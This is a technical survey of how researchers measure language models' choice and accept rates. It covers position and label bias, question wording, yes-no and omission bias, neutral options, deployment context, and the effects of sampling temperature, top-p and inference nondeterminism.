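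Removing the labels altogether forces the model to answer with the name or text of an option. This usually reduced accuracy in Zheng and colleagues' experiments. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a benchmark of cultural values, reports that the drops in those experiments were 2.1 points on MMLU and 7.0 on a test of common sense. Removing the labels may also make models favour the first position more. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) had ten language models write multiple-choice questions and recorded where each model placed the correct answer. Without letters, the correct answers shifted consistently towards the first position. But these models were writing questions, not choosing between given options, so the result is only a reason to check for the same shift in choices.

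Telling the model that the order and labels are randomized doesn't help much either. When Brucks and Toubia added a sentence saying so, GPT-4 still picked the first option 64 percent of the time and the option labelled B 66 percent of the time. The same sentence made Llama 3.1 favour the second option.

### Does the bias belong to the model or the task?

Zheng and colleagues regard the bias as an inherent trait of each model, because a model tended to favour the same letters across different subjects. Llama 30B, for example, favoured "A" and "B" on all of their benchmarks. But those benchmarks all asked exam-style questions in much the same format, and even on these, adding five worked examples to the prompt turned Llama 30B's bias against "C" into a bias towards it.

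The bias varies more when the task varies more. GPT-4 picked B 80 percent of the time when Brucks and Toubia asked which set was closer, and 69 percent when they asked which was farther. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the correct answers to MMLU questions from one letter to another and compared the accuracies. When GPT-5.2 wrote a short reasoning step, its accuracy differed between the best and worst letters by 3.6 points in English and 20.8 points in Chinese. A prior that belonged to the model alone would not change that much with the language. Wang and colleagues found that the lean of 11 models changed direction between two experiments, which also suggests that the bias does not come from the model alone.

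Researchers still disagree about which effect is stronger. Zheng and colleagues criticize Pezeshkpour and Hruschka for attributing the bias to position without testing the labels, and the crossed experiments support a strong label effect when the labels are ordinary letters. The results for GPT-4 suggest that which effect is stronger can depend on the set of labels. Recent studies often can't separate the two effects because they keep the letters in order, as Li and colleagues did with GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4. Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, found that some models avoided option D, and acknowledge that their method can't show whether the letter or the last position was the cause. The newest general-purpose model in the crossed experiments is Llama 3.1, from July 2024, so a researcher who wants the answer for a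 current model has to run all four versions.

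## How much does the wording of an offer change the answer?

A paraphrase rewords the offer to translate a letter without changing its meaning, for example by replacing "Pick one task" with "Choose one of these tasks". A change of answer format keeps the offer but changes how the model has to reply. The question might become "Will you decline?" instead of "Will you accept?", A and B might replace yes and no, or the menu might gain a "no preference" option. A frame adds information, such as who needs the translation or what larger job the model is doing.

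A paraphrase makes the same offer in different words, so any change it causes in the accept rate is measurement error. If a new frame changes the rate, the model may have responded reasonably, since there is better reason to translate a hospital's letter to a patient than a practice exercise. Two answer formats with the same possible answers should give the same accept rate, but a menu with a third answer measures something different.

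Some changes are hard to classify. "Could you help by translating this letter?" looks like a paraphrase, but "help" suggests that somebody needs the translation.

### Paraphrases

Paraphrases alone often have modest effects. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which rated two courses of action in each of 18 moral dilemmas. The 24 equivalent versions of the rating question varied in wording, numerical scale and scale direction. A model's stance was its rating of one course minus its rating of the other, from −1 to +1. After subtracting the noise from repeated sampling, the typical spread in stance across equivalent versions was 0.10 to 0.21, depending on the model and its reasoning setting.

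In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues tested whether paraphrases changed Llama 3.3 70B's choices between pairs of countries. The change was statistically significant in 3 of 30 comparisons. At the usual 5 percent threshold, 30 independent tests would produce three or more significant results by chance about one time in five, so this is weak evidence of an effect. Small effects can still matter when researchers compare models that give similar answers, as Nguyen and Ahmad's survey showed.

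### Accept or decline?

In an invented example, a model can answer the translation offer only with yes or no. It says yes to "Will you accept?" 90 percent of the time and to "Would you rather decline?" 70 percent of the time. Its accept rate is therefore 90 percent under the first wording and 30 percent under the second, an average of 60 percent.

Huang gives two formulas for such a pair. Let p₊ be the probability of taking the offer when "yes" means taking it, and p₋ the probability when "no" means taking it. Then

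z = p₊ + p₋ − 1  and  b = p₊ − p₋

z measures the model's lean towards the offer on a scale from −1 to +1, and b measures its lean towards the word "yes". In the example, z is 0.2 and b is 0.6. The average accept rate contains the same information as z and none about b.

The average correctly estimates the accept rate over an equal mix of the two questions. If the pull towards "yes" is equally strong in log-odds under both questions, the average also shows which way the model leans, because it is above 50 percent only if the model would favour the offer without the pull.

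The 60 percent average doesn't estimate how often the model would accept if the wording didn't influence it. The log-odds of accepting are 2.20 under one wording and −0.85 under the other. Their midpoint, 0.67, corresponds to an accept rate of 66 percent. Accept rates of 99 and 21 percent would also average 60 percent, but their midpoint in log-odds corresponds to 84 percent. The average also doesn't predict what a user will see, because neither wording gets a 60 percent accept rate.

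The two questions in this example also aren't exact opposites. A person can be willing to take on a task and still prefer to be excused from it, so they can coherently answer "yes" to both "Will you accept?" and "Would you rather decline?" If the model treats one as a question about willingness and the other as a question about preference, the average mixes two quantities and estimates neither. "Will you decline?" would be a better counterpart to "Will you accept?"

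### Yes–no bias

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people on realistic moral dilemmas. In a study with 490 human participants, the phrasing of the question influenced the models' decisions even when the physical action stayed the same. All the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no". People showed no such bias, according to PsyPost. The cause is uncertain, but 404 Media reports that the researchers suspect the training that companies use to make chatbots behave well.

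Newer models also have biases of this kind, though not all in the same direction. Huang asked models whether they approved of a course of action and, separately, whether they opposed it. Half the prompts listed "yes" first and the other half listed "no" first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning showed the largest effect, answering "no" to almost everything when "yes" was listed first. In those prompts, its probability of endorsing a course of action was 91 percentage points lower when endorsing it meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". Huang attributes 70 of these points to the word and 21 to its position in the list, but warns that this model produced fewer complete sets of usable replies than planned.

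A model with no opinion might honestly answer that it neither approves nor opposes. To test whether this explained Sonnet 4.5's answers, Huang replaced yes and no with neutral labels such as A and B. If Sonnet 4.5 had no opinion, it should still have favoured the negative answer. It didn't, which suggests that the word "no" was responsible.

GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, behaved in the opposite way. Without reasoning, it had no clear bias between the words yes and no. With A and B, its probability of endorsing a course was 42 points higher when endorsement was the affirmative answer, so a researcher who switched to letters to avoid bias would have introduced it. Huang repeated the test with other labels and reasoning settings, and all 15 estimates showed a pull of 16 to 42 points towards the affirmative answer. In the original format, this pull was probably cancelled by a pull away from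 the word "yes".

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' responses were highly sensitive to changes as simple as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". They argue that earlier conclusions about language models' moral judgements therefore cannot stand.

A small wording effect doesn't always show that a model is robust, because yes–no effects, like position effects, mostly disappear when a model strongly prefers one option. In Huang's experiment, GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, where any pull would have been easy to see, so its near-zero effect is good evidence of robustness. Gemini 3 Flash also had a near-zero effect, but it was close to undecided on only three dilemmas. Huang's fitted model implies that Gemini had a pull of 1.2 log-odds towards "no", partly offset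 by a pull of 0.4 towards the first option.

One way to avoid the problem is to let the model answer in its own words. Huang asked models to state a decision without listing any answers, and two other models, from different families, classified the replies. Both classifiers found a clear decision in 97.5 percent of 23,035 replies, and they never disagreed about which side the model had chosen in those replies. The decisions had a median correlation of 0.87 with the models' ratings of the same dilemmas. Free text therefore works well for these dilemmas, although it requires a second model and an audit of that model's classifications.

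### Omission bias

Questions about accepting an offer often have another asymmetry, because accepting usually means acting and declining means doing nothing. Omission bias is a tendency to prefer inaction even when its consequences change. Cheung and colleagues compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas and found a stronger omission bias in the models.

In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) built a larger test for omission bias from 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend knows how to kill it to end its suffering. In the first version, the friend waits for the driver's instruction; in the second, the friend will go ahead unless the driver objects. Doing nothing leaves the deer alive in the first version and dead in the second, so a model that chooses only by outcome should act in exactly one of them. A model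 that does nothing in both shows omission bias.

Across eight models, the share of pairs with omission bias ranged from 6 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55 percent for Gemma 3 12B. Random answers would produce as many pairs in which the model acts both times as pairs with omission bias. Gemma 3 12B acted both times in only 1 percent of pairs, so randomness can't explain its result. Gemini 2.0 Flash acted both times in 23 percent, so its low omission bias doesn't mean it was consistent.

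In both versions of the question, however, answering "no" means doing nothing, so a model that favours the word "no" would get the same score as a model that avoids acting. The table adds two reworded questions that would distinguish between the two.

| Question | If the driver does nothing | "Yes" means | In OMIT? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will you have your friend euthanize the deer? | The deer keeps suffering | Acting | Yes |
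| Will you leave the deer as it is? | The deer keeps suffering | Doing nothing | No |
| Will you stop your friend from euthanizing the deer? | The friend kills the deer | Acting | Yes |
| Will you let your friend go ahead? | The friend kills the deer | Doing nothing | No |

A model that always avoids acting would answer no, yes, no, yes, while one that always favours the word "no" would answer "no" four times. Since Cheung and colleagues found both biases, both probably affect Lee and colleagues' rates.

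The rates also depend on which scenarios the researchers chose. Lee and colleagues started with 657 usable pairs and kept those on which simulated advocates of different moral theories disagreed. The average omission bias was about 30 percent on the selected pairs and 12 percent on a sample of the others, so the benchmark's rate is higher than a random sample of dilemmas would give.

Whether omission bias is an error depends on one's ethics. People who think causing harm is worse than allowing it could defend doing nothing in both versions, because to them the change of default is relevant. There's less reason to think the default should matter in an offer to translate a letter, so a researcher could compare "Shall I assign you the translation?" with "I've assigned you the translation. Shall I take it off your list?"

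### Menus with a neutral answer

*Mind the Gap* measured how often 24 models give a neutral answer when one is offered. The models compared 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and chose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas where the values conflict. In the abstract comparisons, they chose "Equal Preference" or "Depends" between 48 and 100 percent of the time when those options were available. In the dilemmas, Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 still mostly chose an action, while the 8-billion-parameter versions of Mistral 3 gave neutral answers to nearly every dilemma.

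Allowing neutral answers also changed the study's main result, the correlation between a model's ranking of the values in the abstract and the ranking implied by its choices. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.2 when both tests forced a choice. It rose to about 0.7 when only the abstract comparisons allowed neutral answers, because excluding those answers left only the comparisons on which the model had a clearer view. When both tests allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because too few choices remained to produce a reliable ranking. Someone could therefore conclude that models act on their stated values or that they don't, depending on which tests allowed neutral answers.

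A neutral option also complicates the accept rate. In an invented example, a model accepts an offer 60 times out of 100 when it must either accept or decline. When "Depends" is added as an option, it accepts 20 times, declines 5 times and answers "Depends" 75 times. The accept rate is now 20 percent if "Depends" counts as a valid reply and 80 percent if those replies are left out. Neither figure matches the forced-choice rate of 60 percent. A report should give all three counts, because a single percentage doesn't show how often the model accepted, declined and avoided the choice.

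Neutral answers may reflect indifference or a trained habit of hedging. The models in Huang's study rarely avoided a decision when asked to state one in their own words, even though they did not have to pick a listed answer. The comparison is loose because the dilemmas and models differ, but it suggests that listing "Depends" as an option may encourage models to choose it.

When a model has no preference to follow, unrelated details of the prompt can decide a forced choice. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models choose on behalf of an imaginary user. The prompt specified that the user had no preference about one attribute, such as the colour of a phone case. Changing an unrelated attribute, such as the user's appetite for risk, still changed the probability of choosing a colour by more than 15 points in 38 to 76 percent of test cases,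 depending on the model. The same models, when asked, correctly reported that the user had no preference. When the prompt stated a preference, such shifts occurred in at most 3.6 percent of cases. The study concerns simulated users, not the models' own preferences.

### General questions and concrete cases

Adding a concrete situation can also change a model's answer. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models 23 general questions about principles, then asked them to choose in specific scenarios. One general question was whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. GPT-4.1 answered yes, and it would have an autonomous car swerve into one person to save five pedestrians. When swerving would kill two people, it chose not to swerve.

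To measure such changes, Gu and colleagues asked each model ten paraphrases of each general question and compared how often it chose each principle with how often its choices in the scenarios followed that principle. The two rates differed by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of this comparison because it gave neutral answers to 84 percent of the general questions, even though the prompts asked it to choose. It did pick a side in the concrete scenarios, which is further evidence that a neutral answer to a general question doesn't show that a model will be indifferent in practice.

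Gu and colleagues call the answers to general questions "stated preferences" and the choices in scenarios "revealed preferences". That overstates the difference, because the scenarios are hypothetical too. The model reads a short story and answers A or B, and nothing happens as a result. The dilemmas in *Mind the Gap* have the same limitation. Wang and colleagues' models, however, had to start the task they picked.

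In some pairs, the general question and the scenario are also about different things. One general question is whether people value looks over money when choosing a partner. In the scenario paired with it, the model chooses between two potential partners as either Peter or Kate. GPT-4.1 chose the more attractive partner as Peter and the richer one as Kate. This switch is good evidence of a gender stereotype, since the two versions are otherwise nearly identical. But neither choice contradicts a belief about what people generally do. In the car example, killing two people instead of one is a relevant difference, so changing the answer could be reasonable. The averages of 37 and 36 points combine such cases with real inconsistencies, so they are not an estimate of error.

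### Deployment contexts

Trhlik and colleagues studied a subtler frame, the task the model is doing when it chooses. They placed the same choices in a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video blog script, and also presented them with no context. They named the context in a line at the start of the prompt and added a line after the options telling the model to reason within it. The five models could write up to 768 tokens of reasoning before answering A or B.

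Their first experiment used 15 countries, seven from the Global North (broadly, richer countries) and eight from the Global South. The models decided which of two countries had better vibes, more beautiful people, cooler people or a more interesting culture, and which was more democratic or had a higher life expectancy. Each model made 126,000 choices, comparing all 105 pairs of countries on all six traits in all five contexts, 20 times in each order.

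The researchers compared each model's choices on each trait between every pair of contexts, using only decisions that stayed the same when the order of the options changed. The choices differed significantly in 37 percent of the 300 comparisons. The share was also 37 percent for Llama 3.3 70B alone, compared with 10 percent for paraphrases and 5 percent for changes in temperature. The researchers tested paraphrases only on that model, so the contrast is less certain for the other four.

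An earlier study by Kerche and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT systematically favours the Global North, but in the new experiment this apparent bias also varied with context. Each of the five models leaned further towards the North than its own average when it had no context, and further towards the South in the video blog. The gap between the average ranks of North and South moved by an average of 1.9 places between contexts on the four subjective traits, but by only 0.4 on the two objective traits.

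The second experiment used 50 outcomes, including deaths averted in different regions, gains and losses of money, animals saved, and events such as an AI avoiding shutdown. In every context, each model compared every pair of outcomes ten times in each order. The researchers used these choices to give each outcome a utility, a number that is higher the more often a model prefers that outcome. They set the utility of "no change" to zero. Mazeika and colleagues had used a similar method in 2025 to argue that models have coherent value systems.

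The overall ranking was very stable. The average rank correlation between two contexts was 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. Outcomes moved an average of 2.5 places out of 50, and the largest movements were among animals and human lives. Still, 61 percent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

The researchers also calculated exchange rates, which are ratios of one outcome's utility to another's. For each pair of outcomes, they divided the largest of the five exchange rates by the smallest. The table shows the median of this ratio for each model, along with the results on rankings.

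| Model | Country comparisons that differed | Outcomes that changed rank | Median largest/smallest exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 44% | 1.69 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37% | 60% | 2.15 |
| Qwen3 30B | 35% | 70% | 2.33 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 33% | 60% | 2.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55% | 70% | 3.68 |
| **Average** | **37%** | **61%** | **2.47** |

The exchange rate between money and a human life typically changed by a factor of about 1.9. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video blog and for none in the other three contexts.

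These exchange rates need more caution than the rankings. The largest of five noisy estimates will exceed the smallest even if context has no effect, and comparing contexts two at a time gives a typical change of only 1.55. An exchange rate is also unstable when the utility in its denominator is close to zero. If that utility rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the exchange rate halves, although the model's choices may hardly have changed.

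It is unclear how much of the context effect is an error. A model writing a video blog may reasonably pick the country that its imagined audience would find cooler. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a change in preferences from a change in what the model thinks the user expects. But the audience shouldn't affect answers about life expectancy, which is the same in a school essay and a Reddit post, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices on that question differed significantly in six of the ten pairs of contexts.

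Leaving out the context doesn't solve the problem either. Prompts without context produced a formal style of reasoning with more hedging than any other condition, and their utility rankings were the second most unusual, after Reddit's. The accept rate for an offer presented without context may therefore not carry over to the same offer in the middle of a job.

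## What does sampling temperature do to a choice rate?

Sampling temperature can change an accept rate even when the prompt stays the same. When a model immediately answers with one of two options, the size of the change can be calculated with the softmax formula.

Suppose a model answers the translation offer with a single token, "A" for the translation or "B" for the sorting task. Dividing the softmax probability of "A" by that of "B" cancels everything else in the vocabulary and leaves only their two logits:

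p_A/p_B = exp((z_A − z_B)/T)

At T = 1, the logarithm of this ratio is z_A − z_B, which is the log-odds of choosing the translation. Call it Δ. Among valid replies the two probabilities sum to one, so the probability of choosing the translation at temperature T is

p_T = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/T))

Temperature therefore divides the log-odds by T, which is the same as raising the odds to the power 1/T. A model that takes the translation 70 percent of the time at T = 1 has odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33, and a Δ of 0.85. At T = 0.5 its odds are 2.33 squared, or 5.44, and it takes the translation 84 percent of the time. The table shows the same calculation for three strengths of preference.

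| Temperature | Slight lead | Moderate lead | Strong lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 54% | 97% | 99.98% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 84% | 99% |
| **1** | **51%** | **70%** | **90%** |
| 2 | 50.5% | 60% | 75% |

At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, but as T gets smaller its result approaches the 100 percent in the first row. As T grows, every rate approaches 50 percent.

Each column describes one model with one prompt and one set of logits, so an accept rate is undefined until the temperature is known. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) lists several of the usual settings, which vary widely. In July 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation gave a default of 1.0. The default was 0.8 in llama.cpp, a program for running open-weight models, and 0.6 in the configuration file of Llama 3.1 8B, while Mistral's model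 cards suggested 0.15. Four models that all had a Δ of 0.85 would choose the translation 70, 74, 80 and 99.6 percent of the time at these settings. A researcher who left each model at its default could report a large difference between models with identical preferences.

A rate measured at one temperature can in principle be converted to the rate at another temperature by multiplying its log-odds by the old temperature and dividing by the new one. This works poorly for rates near 0 or 100 percent. If a model accepts 100 times out of 100 at T = 0.25, its rate at T = 1 could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 100 percent.

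### Can temperature change which option leads?

Dividing Δ by a positive temperature can't change its sign. So if each option is a single token, the option that leads at T = 1 within one prompt version also leads at every other temperature.

If several tokens express the same option, temperature can change which option leads. Suppose a model chooses between a translation ("A") and a sorting task ("B"). At T = 1, it answers "A" with 40 percent probability, "B" with 35 percent and a lower-case "b" with 25 percent. If the researcher counts both "B" and "b" as sorting, sorting leads by 60 to 40. Lowering the temperature favors the most probable single token, which is "A", so the translation leads with 58 percent at T = 0.25, and the model always chooses it at T = 0.

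Changing the temperature can also move an average over several prompt versions across 50 percent. If a model takes the translation 95 percent of the time under one wording and 40 percent under each of two others, its average accept rate is 58 percent at T = 1. At T = 0 it accepts only under the first wording, so its average accept rate is 33 percent.

### Preference and position bias shrink together

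A position effect adds to the log-odds, so temperature divides it as well. If d is the preference and p is the position effect, as before, the log-odds are (d + p)/T when the translation comes first and (d − p)/T when it comes second. The ratio of position effect to preference is the same at every temperature.

In the following invented example, d is 0.5 and p is 1.

| Temperature | Translation first | Translation second | Difference | Average |
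|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100 points | 50% |
| 0.25 | 99.8% | 12% | 88 points | 56% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 27% | 68 points | 61% |
| 1 | 82% | 38% | 44 points | 60% |
| 2 | 68% | 44% | 24 points | 56% |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 reduces the effect of option order from 44 percentage points to 24, but it also moves the average choice rate closer to 50 percent. The order bias is still twice as strong as the preference between tasks. A higher temperature makes order effects look smaller without making the model's choices depend more on the tasks.

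Unlike the rate for a single version, the average does not move in one direction as the temperature falls. It rises from 60 percent at T = 1 to 61 percent at T = 0.5, then drops to exactly 50 percent at T = 0, where order decides every choice and the preference no longer shows. Applying the two-option formula directly to the 60 percent average would wrongly predict 69 percent at T = 0.5. Rates therefore have to be converted between temperatures for each version separately, before averaging.

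A low temperature can hide an order effect too. With the two strengths swapped (d = 1, p = 0.5), the model prefers the translation in both positions. Its choice rate differs between the two orders by 20 points at T = 1 and by zero at T = 0.

### A temperature sweep on tool selection

*BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured how temperature affects a choice among five options. Models received requests, such as one for a weather forecast, along with a list of five online tools, any of which could do the job. The study used ten such groups of tools, with 100 requests for each. The models received every request five times, with the list rotated so that each tool came first once.

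An unbiased model would pick each tool a fifth of the time. To measure the bias, the researchers calculated what share of the choices would have to move to make the five tools equally popular:

δ = ½ Σ |P_i − 1/5|

P_i is the share of choices that went to tool i. The result is 0 when all tools have equal shares and 0.8 when a model always picks the same tool. The same calculation for the five positions in the list gives a second result, and the combined measure is the average of the two.

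For GPT-3.5, the combined bias fell from about 0.350 at T = 0 to 0.285 at T = 2. The model favoured much the same tools throughout, but its most extreme preferences became weaker. This agrees with the formula's prediction that a higher temperature reduces a bias without removing it.

The fall is small for such a large change in temperature, though, possibly because the model's top choices already had very large leads. A lead of 8 in log-odds would still produce a rate of 98 percent at T = 2. The model also wrote some brief reasoning before it chose, so temperature affected every token of that reasoning, and the formula for immediate answers doesn't strictly apply. The published figures combine tool preference and position bias, so we can't tell from the sweep whether the two shrank at the same rate.

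Blankenstein and colleagues ran their main comparison of seven models at T = 0.5 and reported position bias and tool bias separately. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had the strongest position bias (0.504) and the weakest tool bias (0.249), while Qwen3 235B had the weakest position bias (0.168) and a tool bias of 0.330. The researchers conclude that models rely more on position when no tool clearly dominates. This fits the evidence that order matters most in close choices, but part of the pattern comes from how position bias is measured. Because the list rotates, a model that always picks the same tool must pick every position equally often.

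### What survives a change of temperature

Rankings tend to be more stable than rates. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of 300 US airports and asked them to write down the probability that a described traveller would fly to each. They collected 600 answers at ten temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0 and measured how much the five most probable destinations overlapped across repeated answers. Their score is the number of destinations two lists share divided by the number that appear in either, so it is 1 for identical lists and 0.67 for lists that share four of their five destinations.

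The average overlap between the top five destinations was 0.93 at T = 0.2 and 0.81 at T = 1.0, with a low of 0.77 at T = 0.8. Between T = 0.2 and T = 1.0, the top five's share of the total probability fell from 54 to 49 percent, and the number of different destinations rose from 33 to 42. Changing the model had a much larger effect, as the average overlap between the top five destinations of Llama's 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter models was only 0.12.

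These figures are probabilities that a model wrote out as text, so they can't be used to predict how temperature would change its actual choices. If a model picked one of two airports with a single token, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 would reduce the rate of its preferred choice from 88 to 60 percent. In the written answers, the probability of the most likely destination fell only from 16.4 to 14.9 percent. Temperature affected how the model wrote its numbers without dividing the log-odds that those numbers describe.

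In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) tested a wider range of temperatures, with nine settings from 0.5 to 4.0. They had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model repeat nine published experiments on business decisions and checked whether it reproduced the human results. Each experiment tested a hypothesis about people, for example that they order too little of a high-profit product and too much of a low-profit one.

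In most of the experiments, the answer was similar at every temperature, but three studies were exceptions. In another study, on how waiting times influence purchases, the model struggled to reproduce the human result at the default temperature but reproduced it at higher ones. The direction of an effect therefore often holds across temperatures, but not reliably enough to skip testing more than one.

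The spread of the answers changed much more. People's orders for the high-profit product covered a wide range, while the model's clustered on a few quantities. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.5 spread the model's orders out and brought them closer to the human distribution. The temperature that gave the closest match differed between experiments, so matching human behaviour doesn't give one natural temperature for measuring a model's choices.

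The small effect of temperature on Trhlik and colleagues' country comparisons fits this pattern, because they also tested for changes in what the model favoured. An accept rate measures how often the model chooses an option, which temperature changes most directly.

### Why long replies fail at high temperatures

A high temperature also makes improbable tokens more likely. Suppose one sensible token has a logit 20 points above each of 100,000 others. At T = 1, the model has a 0.02 percent chance of drawing one of the others. That chance rises to 2 percent at T = 1.3 and to 82 percent at T = 2. A 2 percent risk matters little for a reply of one letter, but in a reply of 200 tokens it would make at least one such token almost certain, and each one can make the text after it less sensible.

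La Rosa tested 13 open-weight models on two sets of questions at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, six models lost 17 to 38 percentage points of accuracy as the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, and the other seven lost at most 10. On a set of school mathematics problems, where replies were about half as long, only two models lost a lot of accuracy.

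Few of the lost points came from wrong answers. In all six fragile models, the share of replies that gave no usable answer or hit the length limit rose by 26 to 78 points, while the share of completed wrong answers stayed flat or fell. Training also affected the size of the loss. Hermes 3, which another developer trained from the same base model as Llama 3.1 8B, lost 19 points, compared with 38 for Llama.

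The study covers models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so it doesn't show how the largest commercial models behave. Recent models can still be fragile. Qwen3.5 9B was, although the other 2026 model tested, Gemma 4 E4B, was not.

Zhang and colleagues saw a similar problem above T = 1.5, where the share of simulations that produced complete, usable answers often dropped sharply. They allowed three attempts at each answer and excluded simulations that still failed, so their high-temperature results cover only the simulations that succeeded. An accept rate that counts only valid replies has the same weakness. If a model becomes incoherent more often when it is about to decline, the accept rate will rise with temperature even though the model's preference hasn't changed. Researchers therefore need to count valid replies separately at each temperature.

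### How top-p changes the rate

Many systems reduce the risk of stray tokens with top-p, a setting that restricts which tokens the model can draw. With a top-p of 0.9, the software keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 0.9, then discards the rest. A top-p of 1 discards nothing.

La Rosa found that this and similar methods recovered most of the accuracy that the fragile models lost at a temperature of 1.3. At temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, the methods did not help models that were already stable.

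For a choice between two options, top-p can remove the less likely one. If a model chooses the translation with a probability of 92 percent, a top-p of 0.9 keeps only the translation, and the observed rate becomes 100 percent. A 70 percent preference is unaffected, because it takes both options to reach 90 percent. With a top-p of 0.9, the other option could therefore have a probability of up to 10 percent even when the observed rate is 100 percent.

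The choice rate also depends on whether the software applies temperature or top-p first. Suppose the model that chooses the translation 70 percent of the time at T = 1 runs with a temperature of 0.25 and a top-p of 0.95. If the software applies temperature first, the translation's probability rises to 97 percent, top-p then removes the sorting task, and the rate is 100 percent. If it applies top-p first, top-p keeps both options and the rate is 97 percent. llama.cpp applies top-p first by default.

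Changing top-p can have a small effect. When Blankenstein and colleagues raised it from 0.7 to 1.0 for GPT-3.5, the combined bias only fell from about 0.346 to 0.340. A report that gives the temperature but not top-p still leaves out part of the sampling method.

### Why temperature zero is not a cure

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, so in principle one reply per prompt version is enough to show which option is most likely. But as Messing warned, the result doesn't show how large that option's lead is, and a tiny change can reverse it. If a new wording lowers the probability of taking the translation from 51 to 49 percent, the accept rate at T = 0 falls from 100 percent to zero.

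Repeated replies can still differ at this setting. The best-known explanation, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) by the AI company Thinking Machines, starts with rounding. Computers round the result of each calculation, so the order of the steps can change the answer. In *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, msuiche gives the example of adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰. The result is 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1.

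A server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order of these calculations. Thinking Machines concluded that replies vary mainly because the load on the server varies, which changes the batch size (reported in Willison, 2025). The same prompt can therefore produce very slightly different logits at busy and quiet times. If two tokens are nearly tied, this difference can change which one scores higher.

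*The Unseen Variable* describes a test in which Thinking Machines requested 1,000 replies to the same prompt from Qwen3 235B at T = 0. The 1,000 replies included 80 different texts. With software whose calculations don't depend on the batch size, all 1,000 were identical. This is strong evidence that batching caused the variation in that system.

According to msuiche, the 80 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, so a one-letter reply to that prompt would have been the same every time. For immediate answers, this kind of variation should matter mainly when the two options are almost tied. A long reply gives the model many more chances to reach a near-tie, after which the texts can diverge.

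More recent results also show variation at T = 0. Huang and colleagues repeated their airport question 20 times at this setting. Llama 3.3 70B named 27 different destinations over the 20 answers, compared with 32 at T = 0.2, and Llama 3.1 8B named 100 at both temperatures. In a single answer at T = 0.2, Llama 3.3 70B named only 19 destinations and Llama 3.1 8B only 29. Huang and colleagues attribute the variation at T = 0 to rounding in the hardware.

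The software that runs the model also matters. La Rosa cites a 2026 study by Masoudian and colleagues that ran three models on five such programs and found that test scores depended on the program, even at T = 0. A company can also replace the model, which no sampling setting can prevent. Blankenstein and colleagues noticed unusually large differences between repeated runs of DeepSeek and traced them to an unannounced update, which affected their runs because the address they used always provided the latest version.

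### When users can't set the temperature

Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting, according to OpenRouter. A researcher who requests T = 0 from such a model may report a deterministic test without having run one. The documented default of 1.0 doesn't establish which temperature the model used, because a general reference page may not describe how every model treats the setting.

For immediate answers, a researcher can use the two-option formula to check whether a service applies the requested temperature. The researcher finds a prompt version that produces a rate of around 70 percent at a requested temperature of 1, then repeats it at 0.25. If the service applies the setting, the rate should rise to about 97 percent. If it stays near 70 percent, the service has probably ignored the request, and the rate was measured at whatever temperature the provider used.

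## Does reasoning before answering make choices steadier?

Reasoning before choosing might make a model give the same answer more often when a researcher repeats the same prompt. It might also make the answer depend less on option order, labels and wording. One can happen without the other. For example, a model that always picks the first option gives the same answer every time the prompt is repeated, but switches its choice whenever the order changes.

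### A sum over reasoning paths

When a model gives a reasoned answer, its probability of choosing option a is

P(a) = Σ_r P(r) · P(a | r)

Here r is one complete reasoning text, P(r) is the probability that the model writes it, and P(a | r) is the probability that the model then chooses a. The sum runs over every reasoning text the model could write.

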